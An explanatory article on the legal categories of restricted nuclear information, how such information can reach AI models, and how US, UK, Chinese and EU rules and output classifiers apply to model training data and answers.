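# Controls on nuclear and weapons information in AI training data and outputs

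## What nuclear and weapons information is restricted, and how does it reach an AI model?

Controls on nuclear and weapons information in artificial intelligence are the laws, agreements and technical measures that limit what a language model can learn about making weapons and what it can include in its answers. A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, which it learns to do from an enormous collection of human writing. Some of that writing touches on weapons, including physics textbooks, declassified histories, reactor safety reports and occasional leaked documents, all available on the open internet. A model trained on these sources can combine information from them for anyone who asks.

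Governments and AI companies usually group the weapons that concern them most as CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Nuclear weapons have the oldest information law of the four. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 successor as the only American statutes, up to the time he wrote, to set up a programme for restricting the spread of information. A developer deciding what a model should not contain can therefore start from legal categories, though they are awkward to apply to a large collection of text.

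### Layers of protection in the United States

Restricted Data is the most tightly held category. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) defines it as all data on designing, making or using nuclear weapons, on producing special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on using that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified the data or moved them to another category. Taken literally, the energy clause would cover much of the physics of an ordinary power station, so the regulations initially presume that basic science, the general effects of nuclear weapons and most civilian reactor technology are unclassified. They initially presume that detailed weapon designs are Restricted Data, along with features of submarine reactors that civilian reactors do not share. Under the "born secret" doctrine, information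 that fits the definition is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produced it.

Formerly Restricted Data is still classified, despite its name. According to a Department of Energy guide to recognising such material, the 1946 Act did not distinguish between how a weapon works and how the military stores and plans to use it. Everyone who handled weapons therefore needed the same high clearance, and soldiers changed posts faster than clearances could be granted. In 1954 Congress created a separate category for information mainly about military use, such as where the armed forces deployed a particular weapon. In 2010, however, an Energy Department official told an advisory board that the category also held "some of the most sensitive design information", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as "Restricted Data"*. The Energy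 Secretary asked Congress in 2011 for the power to move such information back into the Restricted Data category, and the current regulations provide for this.

Two kinds of information rank below these and are protected even though they are unclassified. One is Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI), which is government information about nuclear defence programmes, such as a guard plan for a government plutonium plant. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* (2022), UCNI must belong to the US government or be under its control, and its release must be reasonably likely to cause serious harm by making theft, sabotage or the illegal production of a weapon significantly more likely. Basic scientific information is exempt.

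Safeguards Information concerns the physical security of civilian plants and materials. Examples in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Safeguards Information* include alarm layouts, lock combinations and the patrol schedules of guards at a power station. To see it, a person generally needs a work-related reason, a Federal Bureau of Investigation criminal records check and a finding that they are trustworthy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian plants, notes in *Information Security* that Safeguards Information is handled more like Confidential material, the lowest level of classified information, than like other sensitive unclassified information. Some of it is protected only for a limited time. For example, the schedule for a series of spent fuel shipments stops being Safeguards Information ten days after the last shipment.

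Export controls on technology depend on who receives it. A US company may let its American engineers read a reactor's operating data, but giving the same data to a foreign colleague in the same office can count as an export. The Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions*, on the rules for nuclear technology, gives the example of a Canadian employee, who is covered by a general authorisation, but warns that enrichment and reprocessing technology needs specific approval whatever the destination. Publicly available information falls outside these rules, but an unpublished analysis of it may fall inside them. This distinction complicates the use of AI models, which mainly analyse public information on request.

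The last category is public material that still worries specialists, such as a textbook outline of how uranium enrichment works. US regulations presume that general descriptions of production processes are unclassified, but that the details of the critical steps are Restricted Data. The open literature also contains classified information that was released without authorisation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, such a release does not by itself declassify the information, so a web page that anyone can read may still contain legally classified material. A sufficiently credible leak does, however, lead officials to consider declassification.

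### How Britain protects sensitive nuclear information

The United Kingdom uses one main category for its civil nuclear industry, Sensitive Nuclear Information (SNI). The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003* (2024) gives a working definition of SNI as information that relates to activities at civil nuclear premises and would be valuable to someone planning a hostile act. Most SNI is marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE:SNI, but detailed information that could help an attacker defeat several layers of defence at once is classified SECRET. General material on staffing or security culture does not count as SNI. According to the regulator's *Sensitive Nuclear Information*, protection also applies off site, and the regulator supervises contractors who hold SNI there.

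Criminal law backs up the markings. Under the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001*, disclosing something that might prejudice the security of a nuclear site or nuclear material carries up to seven years in prison if the person intends to prejudice that security or is reckless about doing so. The *Atomic Energy Act 1946* makes it an offence to pass on, without consent, information that one knows describes an atomic energy plant or its processes. That Act lets people repeat information that is already lawfully public, but not information that was leaked in breach of the Act, so British and American law treat leaks in a fairly similar way.

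### Why nuclear information is hard to sort

Senator Brien McMahon's December 1945 bill for the first American law on atomic energy would have left "basic scientific information" free and restricted "related technical information". Quist recounts that the line between them was hard to draw, and the Act passed in August 1946 controlled both. Congress had concluded that atomic weapons, atomic power and atomic science were largely inseparable.

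An episode from 1940 in the same history shows the problem Congress faced. Physicists in the United States measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and chose not to publish the result. The number is a physical property of a common element, and nothing in the wording of their paper would have marked it as a weapons document. But the result showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough.

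The overlap is much wider today. Hospitals use isotopes for scans and cancer treatment. Regulators publish analyses of reactor accidents, and fuel engineers write about enrichment and about criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself. A filter for such words would remove much of the writing on nuclear medicine and most of the writing on reactor safety, and it might well miss a discussion of weapons in plain language.

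Nor is secrecy a property that one can read off the text. When the Energy Department's classification office decides whether new information should be Restricted Data, it weighs whether knowledgeable people already know it, whether it would help a terrorist or a hostile state, and whether publication would benefit public debate or the economy. If significant doubt remains, the office may not classify. Two paragraphs of similar technical depth can come out differently because one of them appeared in a journal thirty years ago. (A machine trained to imitate these decisions would need the history as well as the words.)

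People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm that something in the open literature is secret, or even that it is technically accurate, because the confirmation can do more damage than the original publication. This complicates building a filter for AI models. The obvious method is to have experts label thousands of passages as dangerous or harmless, but labels from people with clearances would reveal which passages contain secrets. The rule also limits testing, since a company without cleared staff cannot tell whether a model's alarming answer is right. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, acknowledges in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public private partnership* that the sensitivity of the subject makes these risks hard for a private company to evaluate alone. It therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of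 the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, NNSA staff spent a year probing the company's models in a secure environment and then wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that they could share with the company. The list describes how worrying conversations differ from those about energy, medicine or policy.

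Information can also become sensitive through compilation, the joining of separately harmless pieces. US classification rules cover two forms of this. Two or more unclassified facts may add up to a classified statement when combined in a specific way, and a large body of unclassified items may merit classification because of its selection, arrangement or completeness. Similarly, under the rules on Safeguards Information, text that officials release must not disclose protected information when a reader combines it with other, unprotected text. Time and patience limit human compilers much more than language models, and inspecting documents one at a time will not catch sensitive combinations.

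### How information reaches a model

Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. A developer collects vast amounts of text from web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code, and a training program has the model predict the next fragment of each document. After each round of predictions, the program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make later predictions more accurate. The final weights are not a library of the documents, but the model can still reproduce some passages word for word, particularly ones that appeared many times in the collection, and can restate much more in different words. The software that gathers the text cannot distinguish a leaked page that is still legally secret from any other page.

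Fine-tuning comes next and uses a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, hold a conversation and decline certain requests. Customers also fine-tune models, which is another way protected information can enter them. If a nuclear utility trained a model on its own security plans, Safeguards Information could end up in the weights. Any employee with access to the model might then be able to retrieve it, including those who have not passed the background check.

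A model can also receive information after training. A user may paste in a report, or a connected search tool may fetch relevant documents, which is called retrieval. The model works from that text during the conversation, and its weights do not change. Even if a developer removed every trace of a subject from the pretraining data, the model could still summarise a paper on it that a user supplied.

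Finally, a model can infer things that no document in its training data contained. Suppose a job advertisement, a planning notice and a photograph in a local newspaper each disclose something trivial about a site, but together suggest when its guards change shift. A model with access to all three may infer the shift times when answering an ordinary question. This is also compilation, but done on demand, and a developer cannot find the secret by searching the training data because no single document contains it. Outsiders are badly placed to determine how far current models can do this with nuclear weapons information.

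### Where a control can act

A developer can intervene at four points: the training data, the weights, the outputs and user access.

Work on the data means training-data filtering, which removes chosen documents or passages before a model learns from them. Filtering faces all the sorting difficulties just described. Work on the weights changes an existing model. Fine-tuning can teach it to refuse, and unlearning aims to go further, so that the model no longer shows a chosen body of knowledge. Output controls leave the model unchanged and monitor the conversation, usually with a classifier, a second model that labels a question or an answer as concerning or benign and can trigger a block or a human review. Access controls apply to the person asking. A company can verify identities, close accounts, or reserve some capabilities for vetted users, much as the rules on Safeguards Information require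 a need to know.

Which of these four points remain available depends on how the developer releases the model. A closed model runs on computers that the developer or its partners control, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface, so all four remain available. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can run the model on private hardware. There, no classifier screens its use unless the new operator installs one, and nobody checks who the users are. Only the developer's earlier work on the data and the weights still applies, and the new operator can fine-tune the weights again.

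Classifiers appear at several of these points, since they can sort training documents as well as conversations. They can pass a dangerous item as harmless (a false negative) or flag a harmless one, such as a student's question about reactor fuel (a false positive). The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that are flagged. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the classifier Anthropic built from the NNSA's list caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries in tests and flagged no harmless ones.

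A score of zero false positives is good news, but how good depends on the size of the test. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, a classifier that makes no mistakes on 300 harmless conversations could still wrongly flag about 1% of harmless conversations in general. Even that rate can produce mostly false alarms when the target is rare, as dangerous conversations probably are. In a hypothetical set of a million conversations on nuclear subjects, 100 are dangerous. A classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would catch 95, miss five, and flag about 10,000 harmless conversations, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

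A classifier typically gives each item a score, and developers choose the score above which the system acts. A lower threshold catches more dangerous conversations but also blocks more harmless ones with students and engineers. The right threshold depends on how bad one missed conversation would be compared with thousands of needless refusals, which test results don't measure.

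## Does the law on nuclear secrets apply to AI models?

American law on nuclear secrets probably covers some of what AI models can write, although no court has ruled on the question. Under the Atomic Energy Act, whether information is secret depends on its subject, not on who or what produced it. *AI “Born Secret”?*, by Zhang and Henderson of Princeton University, argues that a weapon design from a model could therefore be secret as soon as it appeared on a user's screen, and that the published weights of a model able to produce one might be secret too. Their case is fairly strong on whether the information would be secret, but weaker on whether anyone would have committed a crime.

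### What the Atomic Energy Act forbids

The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" certain subjects, whether or not the data belong to the government or come from government work. The 1946 version covered the manufacture and use of weapons, and Quist notes that Congress added their design in 1954. The definition therefore includes designs for weapons that no one has built.

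An ordinary military secret is classified only when officials decide to classify it, whereas Restricted Data is "born secret", meaning it is classified as soon as it exists. A private researcher without a security clearance could therefore work out a piece of Restricted Data and have no right to keep their own notes. However, Quist explains that the Atomic Energy Act does not forbid generating Restricted Data, though it does forbid communicating it to people who lack authority to receive it.

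Communicating Restricted Data is a crime under Section 224 of the Act, which *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) quotes, when the person acts with "intent to injure the United States" or "intent to secure an advantage to any foreign nation". According to Zhang and Henderson, having "reason to believe such data will be utilized to injure" the country is also enough, and people who receive or tamper with Restricted Data can commit an offence too. The penalties are fines and imprisonment.

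The Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction (an order forbidding an action) against anyone who "is about to" violate the Act.

The government has seldom used these powers in public. Mark and Scher explain that a trial can force officials to reveal or confirm the secrets they want to protect, so officials often prefer internal discipline. When prosecutors bring charges, they tend to rely on espionage law. In 2008, for example, the authorities arrested an American for passing an Israeli contact about 150 documents, some containing Restricted Data on nuclear weapons. They charged him with espionage rather than an offence under the Atomic Energy Act.

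Private publishers and companies mostly did as the government asked. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear programme, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. Quist recounts that the magazine removed several sentences and destroyed their printing plates, along with 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s, at the Commission's request, four companies gave up private research on enriching uranium with centrifuges. No case tested the born secret doctrine in court until a magazine refused to comply.

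### United States v. Progressive

In 1979 the political magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish Howard Morland's article "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It". Morland had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees and pieced together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. His material was publicly available, but by combining it he had described an advance in weapons physics that few people knew about.

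The government sued in a federal trial court in Wisconsin to stop publication of Morland's article. It accepted that the nuclear science in the article was in the public domain, but argued that the danger came from "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Under this compilation argument, Morland could have created a secret by combining pieces of information that were each public.

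Judge Warren had to consider the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in the Pentagon Papers case. The Court had refused to stop the *New York Times* from publishing a classified Defense Department study because the government had not shown that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Warren concluded that the hydrogen bomb article was different. According to Mark and Scher, he reasoned that free speech could not be so absolute that it protected information destructive enough to end both free speech and life. He granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds while a case continues.

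After another newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter containing essentially the same information, the government dropped its suit and the court lifted the injunction. The case never reached a final judgment, and no appeal court ruled on whether Warren had been right. When Quist wrote his history, the case was still the only one in which the government had gone to court over Restricted Data against a private party that refused to comply.

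### From a magazine article to a model's answer

A language model can combine public sources into an answer much faster than Morland could. Zhang and Henderson argue that a court following *Progressive* could treat such an answer as Restricted Data even if every fact in it came from the open internet. They also point out that independent discovery is no defence under the Act, so it would not help to show that the model had never seen a classified document. They think there is a "high chance" of liability when a model outputs sensitive nuclear information.

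The first part of this argument looks sound, because the phrase "all data concerning" weapon design is broad and does not exclude text from a machine. But many alarming answers would still not be Restricted Data, since a model may repeat unclassified material, such as basic physics, in a confident tone that makes it sound secret. A model's answer may also be wrong. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, officials can classify new information as Restricted Data only if they could reasonably expect its release to cause undue risk to the nation's defence and security, and a bomb design that would not work may pose little risk.

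### Who would be doing the communicating?

A model cannot commit a crime because it is not a legal person. Its answer can violate section 224 only if the company that runs the model or the person using it has communicated Restricted Data to someone.

A court could decide that the company communicates every answer it sends to a customer, much as a magazine communicates a freelance writer's article. Zhang and Henderson appear to assume something like this. Or it could see the model as a tool and the answer as the user's own work. Mark and Scher expect courts to take roughly that approach to free speech, treating what a model writes as an amplified form of the user's speech. Under the Atomic Energy Act, this approach would mean that a user who obtained a weapon design and showed it to nobody had generated Restricted Data without communicating it, which the Act permits. The user would commit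 an offence later if they sent the design to a friend while having reason to believe that someone would use it against the United States.

The tool comparison is less convincing when the user knows no physics, because information has then travelled from a company's computers to a person who did not have it, and "communicated" seems a natural word for that. The comparison works better when someone runs an open-weight model on their own machine, because no company sends them anything when they use it. The remaining question is whether the developer communicated the information earlier, by publishing the weights.

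### What would they have to know?

Even if a developer counts as communicating its model's answers, section 224 requires a guilty state of mind. AI companies do not want to injure the United States, so a prosecutor would have to show that they had "reason to believe" the information could do so. Zhang and Henderson think this may not be hard to prove. On their reading of *Progressive*, Judge Warren did not look closely at what the magazine's editors believed. Once he was satisfied that the article could injure the country, he assumed they had reason to believe it could. The companies' own statements could also help the government's case. In October 2024, for instance, Anthropic wrote that it was "substantially closer" to the CBRN risks it had warned about a year earlier.

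Warren's approach is a limited guide, however, because he was deciding whether to issue a temporary order in a civil case. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the statute refers to data that "will be" used to injure the United States, a stronger phrase than "could be". The editors also knew exactly what their article contained and had heard the government's objections by the time of the hearing, whereas a developer cannot read its model's answers before the model writes them. A public warning that models may someday help with weapons is not the same as knowledge that a particular answer contains a particular secret.

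Developers without cleared staff may have trouble finding out whether their models produce Restricted Data, even if they want to know. Government testing could help them find out. If the National Nuclear Security Administration privately told a company that its model was producing Restricted Data, and the company released the model unchanged, it could hardly claim ignorance.

A developer that tests its models thoroughly and publishes its concerns gives prosecutors more evidence than one that does neither, so developers have a reason to test and disclose less. There is no sign that the government has ever used a company's openness against it, but a cautious lawyer might still advise a developer to write less down.

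The easiest case to prosecute would be someone who used a model to work out a weapon design and then passed the design to a foreign government, intending to help that government. This would clearly fit the offence, and the model's part in the work would make little difference.

### Could the weights themselves be secret?

Zhang and Henderson distinguish between closed and open-weight models. They suggest that if the public can retrieve nuclear secrets from an open-weight model, the model could be born secret from the moment training encoded the information in it, though perhaps only the weights responsible for that information would be secret. If a developer can stop a closed model from revealing the information, for example by filtering its outputs, they think the model itself might not be secret and only its outputs would be.

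The definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations separate information, meaning facts or knowledge, from the "matter" that holds it. Classified matter is anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals classified information". On these definitions, a file of weights would not be Restricted Data, but it could be classified matter. A filter would not change the file's status, just as locking a secret document in a safe does not declassify it, but it would stop the developer from communicating the secret to the public, which is the part that section 224 punishes. Even with a filter, the developer of a closed model could be storing classified matter on ordinary commercial servers, while engineers without clearances work on it every day.

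It is also unclear what it means for weights to contain something. If a model can recite a leaked document word for word, it seems fair to say that the weights contain it. But another model might only be able to work out a design from general physics, after a long series of questions from a skilled user. That is closer to the abilities of a good physicist, which nobody thinks of as classified. If only some of the weights might be secret, someone would have to find them, which is a practical problem because, as Mark and Scher note, researchers still largely do not understand how these models work internally.

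Whatever the right legal description, an injunction would be useful only before an open release, and the government would have to know about the danger in time to ask for one. Zhang and Henderson stress that nobody can take back published weights. Publication of the *Press Connection* letter ended the government's case in 1979, and copies of a popular model spread much further than one issue of a local newspaper. According to Zhang and Henderson, the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to examine a suspect model's outputs.

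They would prefer the government to set clear thresholds in advance, with guidance on how to evaluate models and a process open to small developers that have no contacts in Washington. Their proposed evaluations would also cover AI systems that do scientific research on their own and might reconstruct secrets in the process. Quist describes a rough precedent for such a threshold in an exception for new methods of separating isotopes. Research on these methods could stay unclassified until it showed a reasonable potential to separate practical quantities of special nuclear material.

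### The free speech objections

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech, and courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are government orders that stop speech before it happens. An injunction under the Atomic Energy Act is a prior restraint. Mark and Scher, who work at organisations concerned with AI risk, favour restricting dangerous models, so their doubts about what the Constitution would allow deserve some weight. They write mainly about licensing AI models and classifying AI research, but much of their analysis also applies to nuclear information.

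They expect the First Amendment to protect training algorithms, since people write, read and discuss them, but probably not the weights. They compare weights to object code, the version of a program that a machine runs and people rarely read. According to them, an appeal court declined to protect object code in *Bernstein v. US Department of State*, a 1990s case about an academic's encryption software. They think a model's answers probably are protected, partly because the user is speaking through the model and partly because the First Amendment also protects people who want to listen. If they are right, the government could block the release of weights more easily than it could stop someone from publishing a model's answers.

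Another problem is that a general rule against answers about nuclear weapons would restrict speech by its topic. Courts ordinarily uphold such a rule only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Mark and Scher think a rule could meet that test. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity from training two designated terrorist groups in conflict resolution, without requiring proof that either group was about to attack the United States. Courts have also let the government regulate software for what it does. In 2008 a federal court in Arizona upheld the indictment of an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear reactor simulation software, despite his argument that code is speech.

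An injunction against publication would have to meet the tougher standard from the Pentagon Papers case. Mark and Scher doubt that restrictions on AI research could meet it, because nobody has yet demonstrated the kind of destruction they are supposed to prevent. This doubt has less force for nuclear weapons, whose effects are well known. The government might instead struggle to show that the damage would be immediate, because anyone who obtained a design would still need plutonium or highly enriched uranium and the means to work with it.

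*Progressive* is of limited help to the government. It was a preliminary decision by a single trial judge, no higher court reviewed it, and, as Zhang and Henderson acknowledge, it does not bind other courts. But the born secret provisions remain in force until Congress repeals them or a court strikes them down, and a publisher who tested them would take a serious risk. Morland kept criticising the doctrine for decades. In a 2005 article that Mark and Scher quote, he objected that it covers the use of nuclear weapons as well as their manufacture, and so removes from free debate "the only public policy that has ever risked the survival of the nation".

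### Limits in the Energy Department's own rules

The Energy Department's own rules also limit its power to classify privately generated information. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify such information as Restricted Data. They must do so in writing and cannot delegate the task. The department must then announce the decision in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, but need not give any details. Quist reports that the first such decision, in June 2001, concerned SILEX, a private process for separating isotopes with lasers.

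This procedure suits a company with one sensitive invention better than it suits a chatbot that writes something different for each user. The Secretary could not review each answer, but a single decision could cover an idea wherever it appeared, because the Secretary classifies information rather than specific documents.

The procedure is also in tension with the born secret doctrine, because if the Act makes information secret automatically, it is hard to see what the Secretary's signature adds. Quist thinks the department's rules wrongly suggest that officials have the power to classify Restricted Data, when Congress has already classified it and officials can only decide whether something fits the definition. A prosecutor could use this argument to claim that a model's answer was secret from the start. The defence could reply that the department's regulation requires a written decision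 for private information, and that nobody had made one. No court has had to choose between these positions.

The rules also forbid officials from classifying information to hide mistakes, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. The department therefore could not properly use nuclear secrecy to hold back one AI company for the benefit of another. The Act also does not give the department general control over powerful models. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has that authority and that Congress would have to create it.

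The department's classification rules, revised in 2018, apply to any person who generates information that has the potential to be Restricted Data. If asking a chatbot counts as generating information, that could include a great many people. The department does not seem to have had AI users in mind when it made the revisions. In explaining the changes to the Code of Federal Regulations, it described the number of private entities with access to Restricted Data as "very small", and mentioned holders of special access permits and companies working on isotope separation.

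The regulation contains no official position on Restricted Data generated by AI, and Zhang and Henderson cite none. No one appears to have published a reply to their argument. *Federalism, the Atomic Energy Act, and Artificial Intelligence*, a short notice on a website about federalism, directs readers to their article but does not assess it.

### Could states make their own rules?

If federal law already governs nuclear information in AI models, states may have little room to regulate it. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, and sometimes it bars states from regulating a whole subject even though Congress never expressly said so, which is called field preemption. Zhang and Henderson raise the issue in connection with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed. The bill would have made developers of certain large models liable for critical harms, including mass casualties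 from CBRN weapons. The born secret provisions are meant to prevent much the same harm from nuclear weapons. Zhang and Henderson argue that because the Atomic Energy Act has no savings clause (a provision that preserves other laws), the federal government may already have exclusive authority over the risks of nuclear information.

The claim about the savings clause is open to challenge. Section 146 of the Act, which Quist quotes, provides that the main sections on Restricted Data "shall not exclude the applicable provisions of any other laws", so long as no government agency uses those laws inconsistently with the Act. This looks like at least a partial savings clause, but it may do little to preserve state laws. Congress may have meant only other federal laws, such as the Espionage Act, and Quist reads the exception as giving the Atomic Energy Act priority over any other law on controlling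 Restricted Data.

A state could also argue that its law regulates something else, since the Atomic Energy Act controls who may receive certain information, whereas liability under SB 1047 depended on a disaster. A court might accept that distinction. It might equally reason that developers facing enormous damages would restrict nuclear information to protect themselves, so the state would be regulating the information indirectly. Congress could settle the matter by expressly overriding state AI laws, as an early version of the 2025 federal budget bill would have done for ten years.

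Even a successful challenge based on the Atomic Energy Act would affect only part of a typical CBRN law. Restricted Data does not cover nerve agents or viruses. A device that scattered radioactive material from a hospital machine would probably fall outside the definition too, because it is not a nuclear weapon and making it does not involve producing special nuclear material. A court could strike down a state's rules on nuclear weapons information and leave the rest of the law in place.

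## What do AI governance rules require of developers?

AI governance rules seldom specify which nuclear information developers should keep out of a model. A Chinese government-backed framework recommends excluding sensitive weapons data from training but does not define that data. European and American rules mostly require the largest developers to assess whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, choose their own safeguards and report on them. A developer could comply with most of these rules without removing anything from its training data.

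### China's clause on weapons data

The most direct rule on training data is in the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) from TC260, a Chinese cybersecurity committee that drafts many of the country's technical standards for AI. The framework tells developers to select training data strictly "to ensure exclusion of sensitive data in high-risk fields", and gives "nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons and missiles" as examples.

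Unlike the usual CBRN grouping, these examples include missiles and don't mention radiological weapons, though the words "such as" before the list mean that radiological weapons could still be covered. A bigger problem is that the clause does not explain what makes data sensitive. One developer could remove a few leaked weapon documents, another could remove most nuclear engineering material, and both could claim to have followed the clause.

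TC260 worries that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, acquire and use these weapons. It therefore proposes controls on access as well as data. Providers should limit a service to its intended purpose, remove features that people might abuse, and get better at tracing how customers use it. These measures suit a closed model, but they do little once a developer has published a model's weights. Chinese developers increasingly promote open-weight models, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. For those models, the clause on training data matters more than the access controls.

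TC260 released version 2.0 in September 2025, keeping the clause and adding a warning about retrieval, which Jiang (2025) quotes in the *China Daily* article *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*. According to the warning, training data may include "foundational knowledge" about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, some systems also have retrieval tools, and without effective governance, extremists or terrorists could use these capabilities to acquire know-how and even make weapons. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern AI model inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge, which has both peaceful and military uses.

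The clause on training data does not cover information a model retrieves after training. Covering it would require a separate control on what the search tool can access or what the model can answer.

The remedy also does not match the danger TC260 describes. If the danger comes from foundational knowledge, removing only "sensitive" data will leave most of that knowledge in place. Removing the foundations too would leave the model with little physics or chemistry.

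TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published in September, adds an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. According to the announcement by the state news agency Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), version 3.0 still classifies risks and matches them with technical and governance measures. The wording on weapons data quoted above comes from the first two versions.

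### How much force does the framework have?

The framework is guidance, so a developer that ignores it breaks no law. Sheehan and Singer, who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, compare version 2.0 with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI risk framework. But they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and regulations much faster.

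They have some evidence for this. TC260 works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet and AI regulator, which guided the project. Alibaba and Huawei were among the companies that contributed to version 2.0. In January 2025, four months after the first version, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to put it into practice. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write another standard, on grading AI risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), a summary by a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists five grades, from "low" to "extremely serious".

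Sheehan and Singer conclude that the weapons clause is aimed mainly at a domestic audience, although TC260's publication of the framework in English as well as Chinese and its call for international cooperation could suggest a diplomatic purpose. The regulator released version 2.0 at a national cybersecurity event, a week before a United Nations meeting at which China presented a different AI initiative. Even so, China's binding AI rules have mainly aimed to control political content, and it is unclear how much priority officials give to weapons among the framework's nearly thirty risks.

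### How Chinese developers sample and reject data

China also has national standards with detailed procedures for checking training data. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) issued two that took effect on 1 November 2025. *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025) covers data for pretraining and fine-tuning. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) covers generative AI services as a whole and supplies the list of risks that both standards use.

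Before collecting data, a developer must randomly sample the proposed source, such as a website, a commercial supplier or an open dataset. If more than 5% of the sampled content contains "illegal and unhealthy information", the developer must not collect from that source. After collection, the developer must sample again and cannot train on any source that exceeds 5%. It must then filter all the remaining data using methods such as keywords, classifiers and human spot checks, and keep a record of what it did.

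An assessor can test the result in two ways. People read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, at least 96% of which must be free of the listed risks. Software checks at least 10% of the collection, and at least 98% of that sample must be free of them. The services standard also describes a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which developers should update weekly.

Nuclear weapons do not appear in the list of risks. For training data, "illegal and unhealthy information" mainly means 29 kinds of content, including incitement to subvert the state, promotion of terrorism, discrimination, and infringement of copyright or privacy. The same filters therefore serve political censorship. Secret information about Chinese warheads would presumably count as harmful to national security or as content that another law prohibits. But a filter built from this list could easily miss a neutral technical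 description of another country's weapon, because the text would not promote terrorism or discriminate against anyone.

This omission is surprising because TC260 wrote the framework and administers both standards. An earlier version of the training-data standard, SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), predates the framework and lists the same 29 risks. TC260 published the framework, with its clause on weapons, in September 2024. The final standard followed in April 2025. It added a 5% limit on sources and made the samples for some checks ten times as large, but its list of risks still did not mention weapons.

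Adding weapons to the list would not be enough, because the procedure tolerates small amounts of bad content. That tolerance makes sense for insults or propaganda, which do most of their damage in bulk, but even a few documents containing weapons information could do serious harm. If one document in a million contained sensitive weapons information, a random sample of 4,000 documents would have only about a 0.4% chance of including any. In a collection of a billion documents, the 2% allowance in the software check would allow 20 million bad ones.

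The services standard similarly tolerates some risky outputs. At least 90% of sampled answers must be free of the listed risks, which would be far too low a pass mark for weapon designs. The standard also includes a useful protection against excessive caution. A model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or clearly designed to draw out prohibited content, but "all other questions shall be answered". Developers test this with at least 500 questions that a model should not refuse. The required topics include Chinese history, culture, gender and health, but not nuclear science, so a model could pass while refusing students' questions about reactors.

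The standards' reference numbers begin with GB/T, which marks them as recommended rather than compulsory. But the services standard supports the registration of AI services that could influence public opinion, and a poor assessment could delay a launch. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the services standard, doubts that the standard's stricter measures are enforceable, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

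### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It places the strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models that could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models, protect them from theft, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Act's introductory text lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among its examples, including the possibility that a model might make it easier to develop a weapon.

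None of these duties requires a developer to remove weapons information from training data, but the Act requires technical documentation that describes where the data came from and how the developer cleaned and filtered it. Developers must also publish a summary of their training content. The EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, can ask to see the documentation, so it could discover that a developer had not filtered out nuclear weapons information. The lack of filtering alone would not break the Act, because the developer might have controlled the risk in another way.

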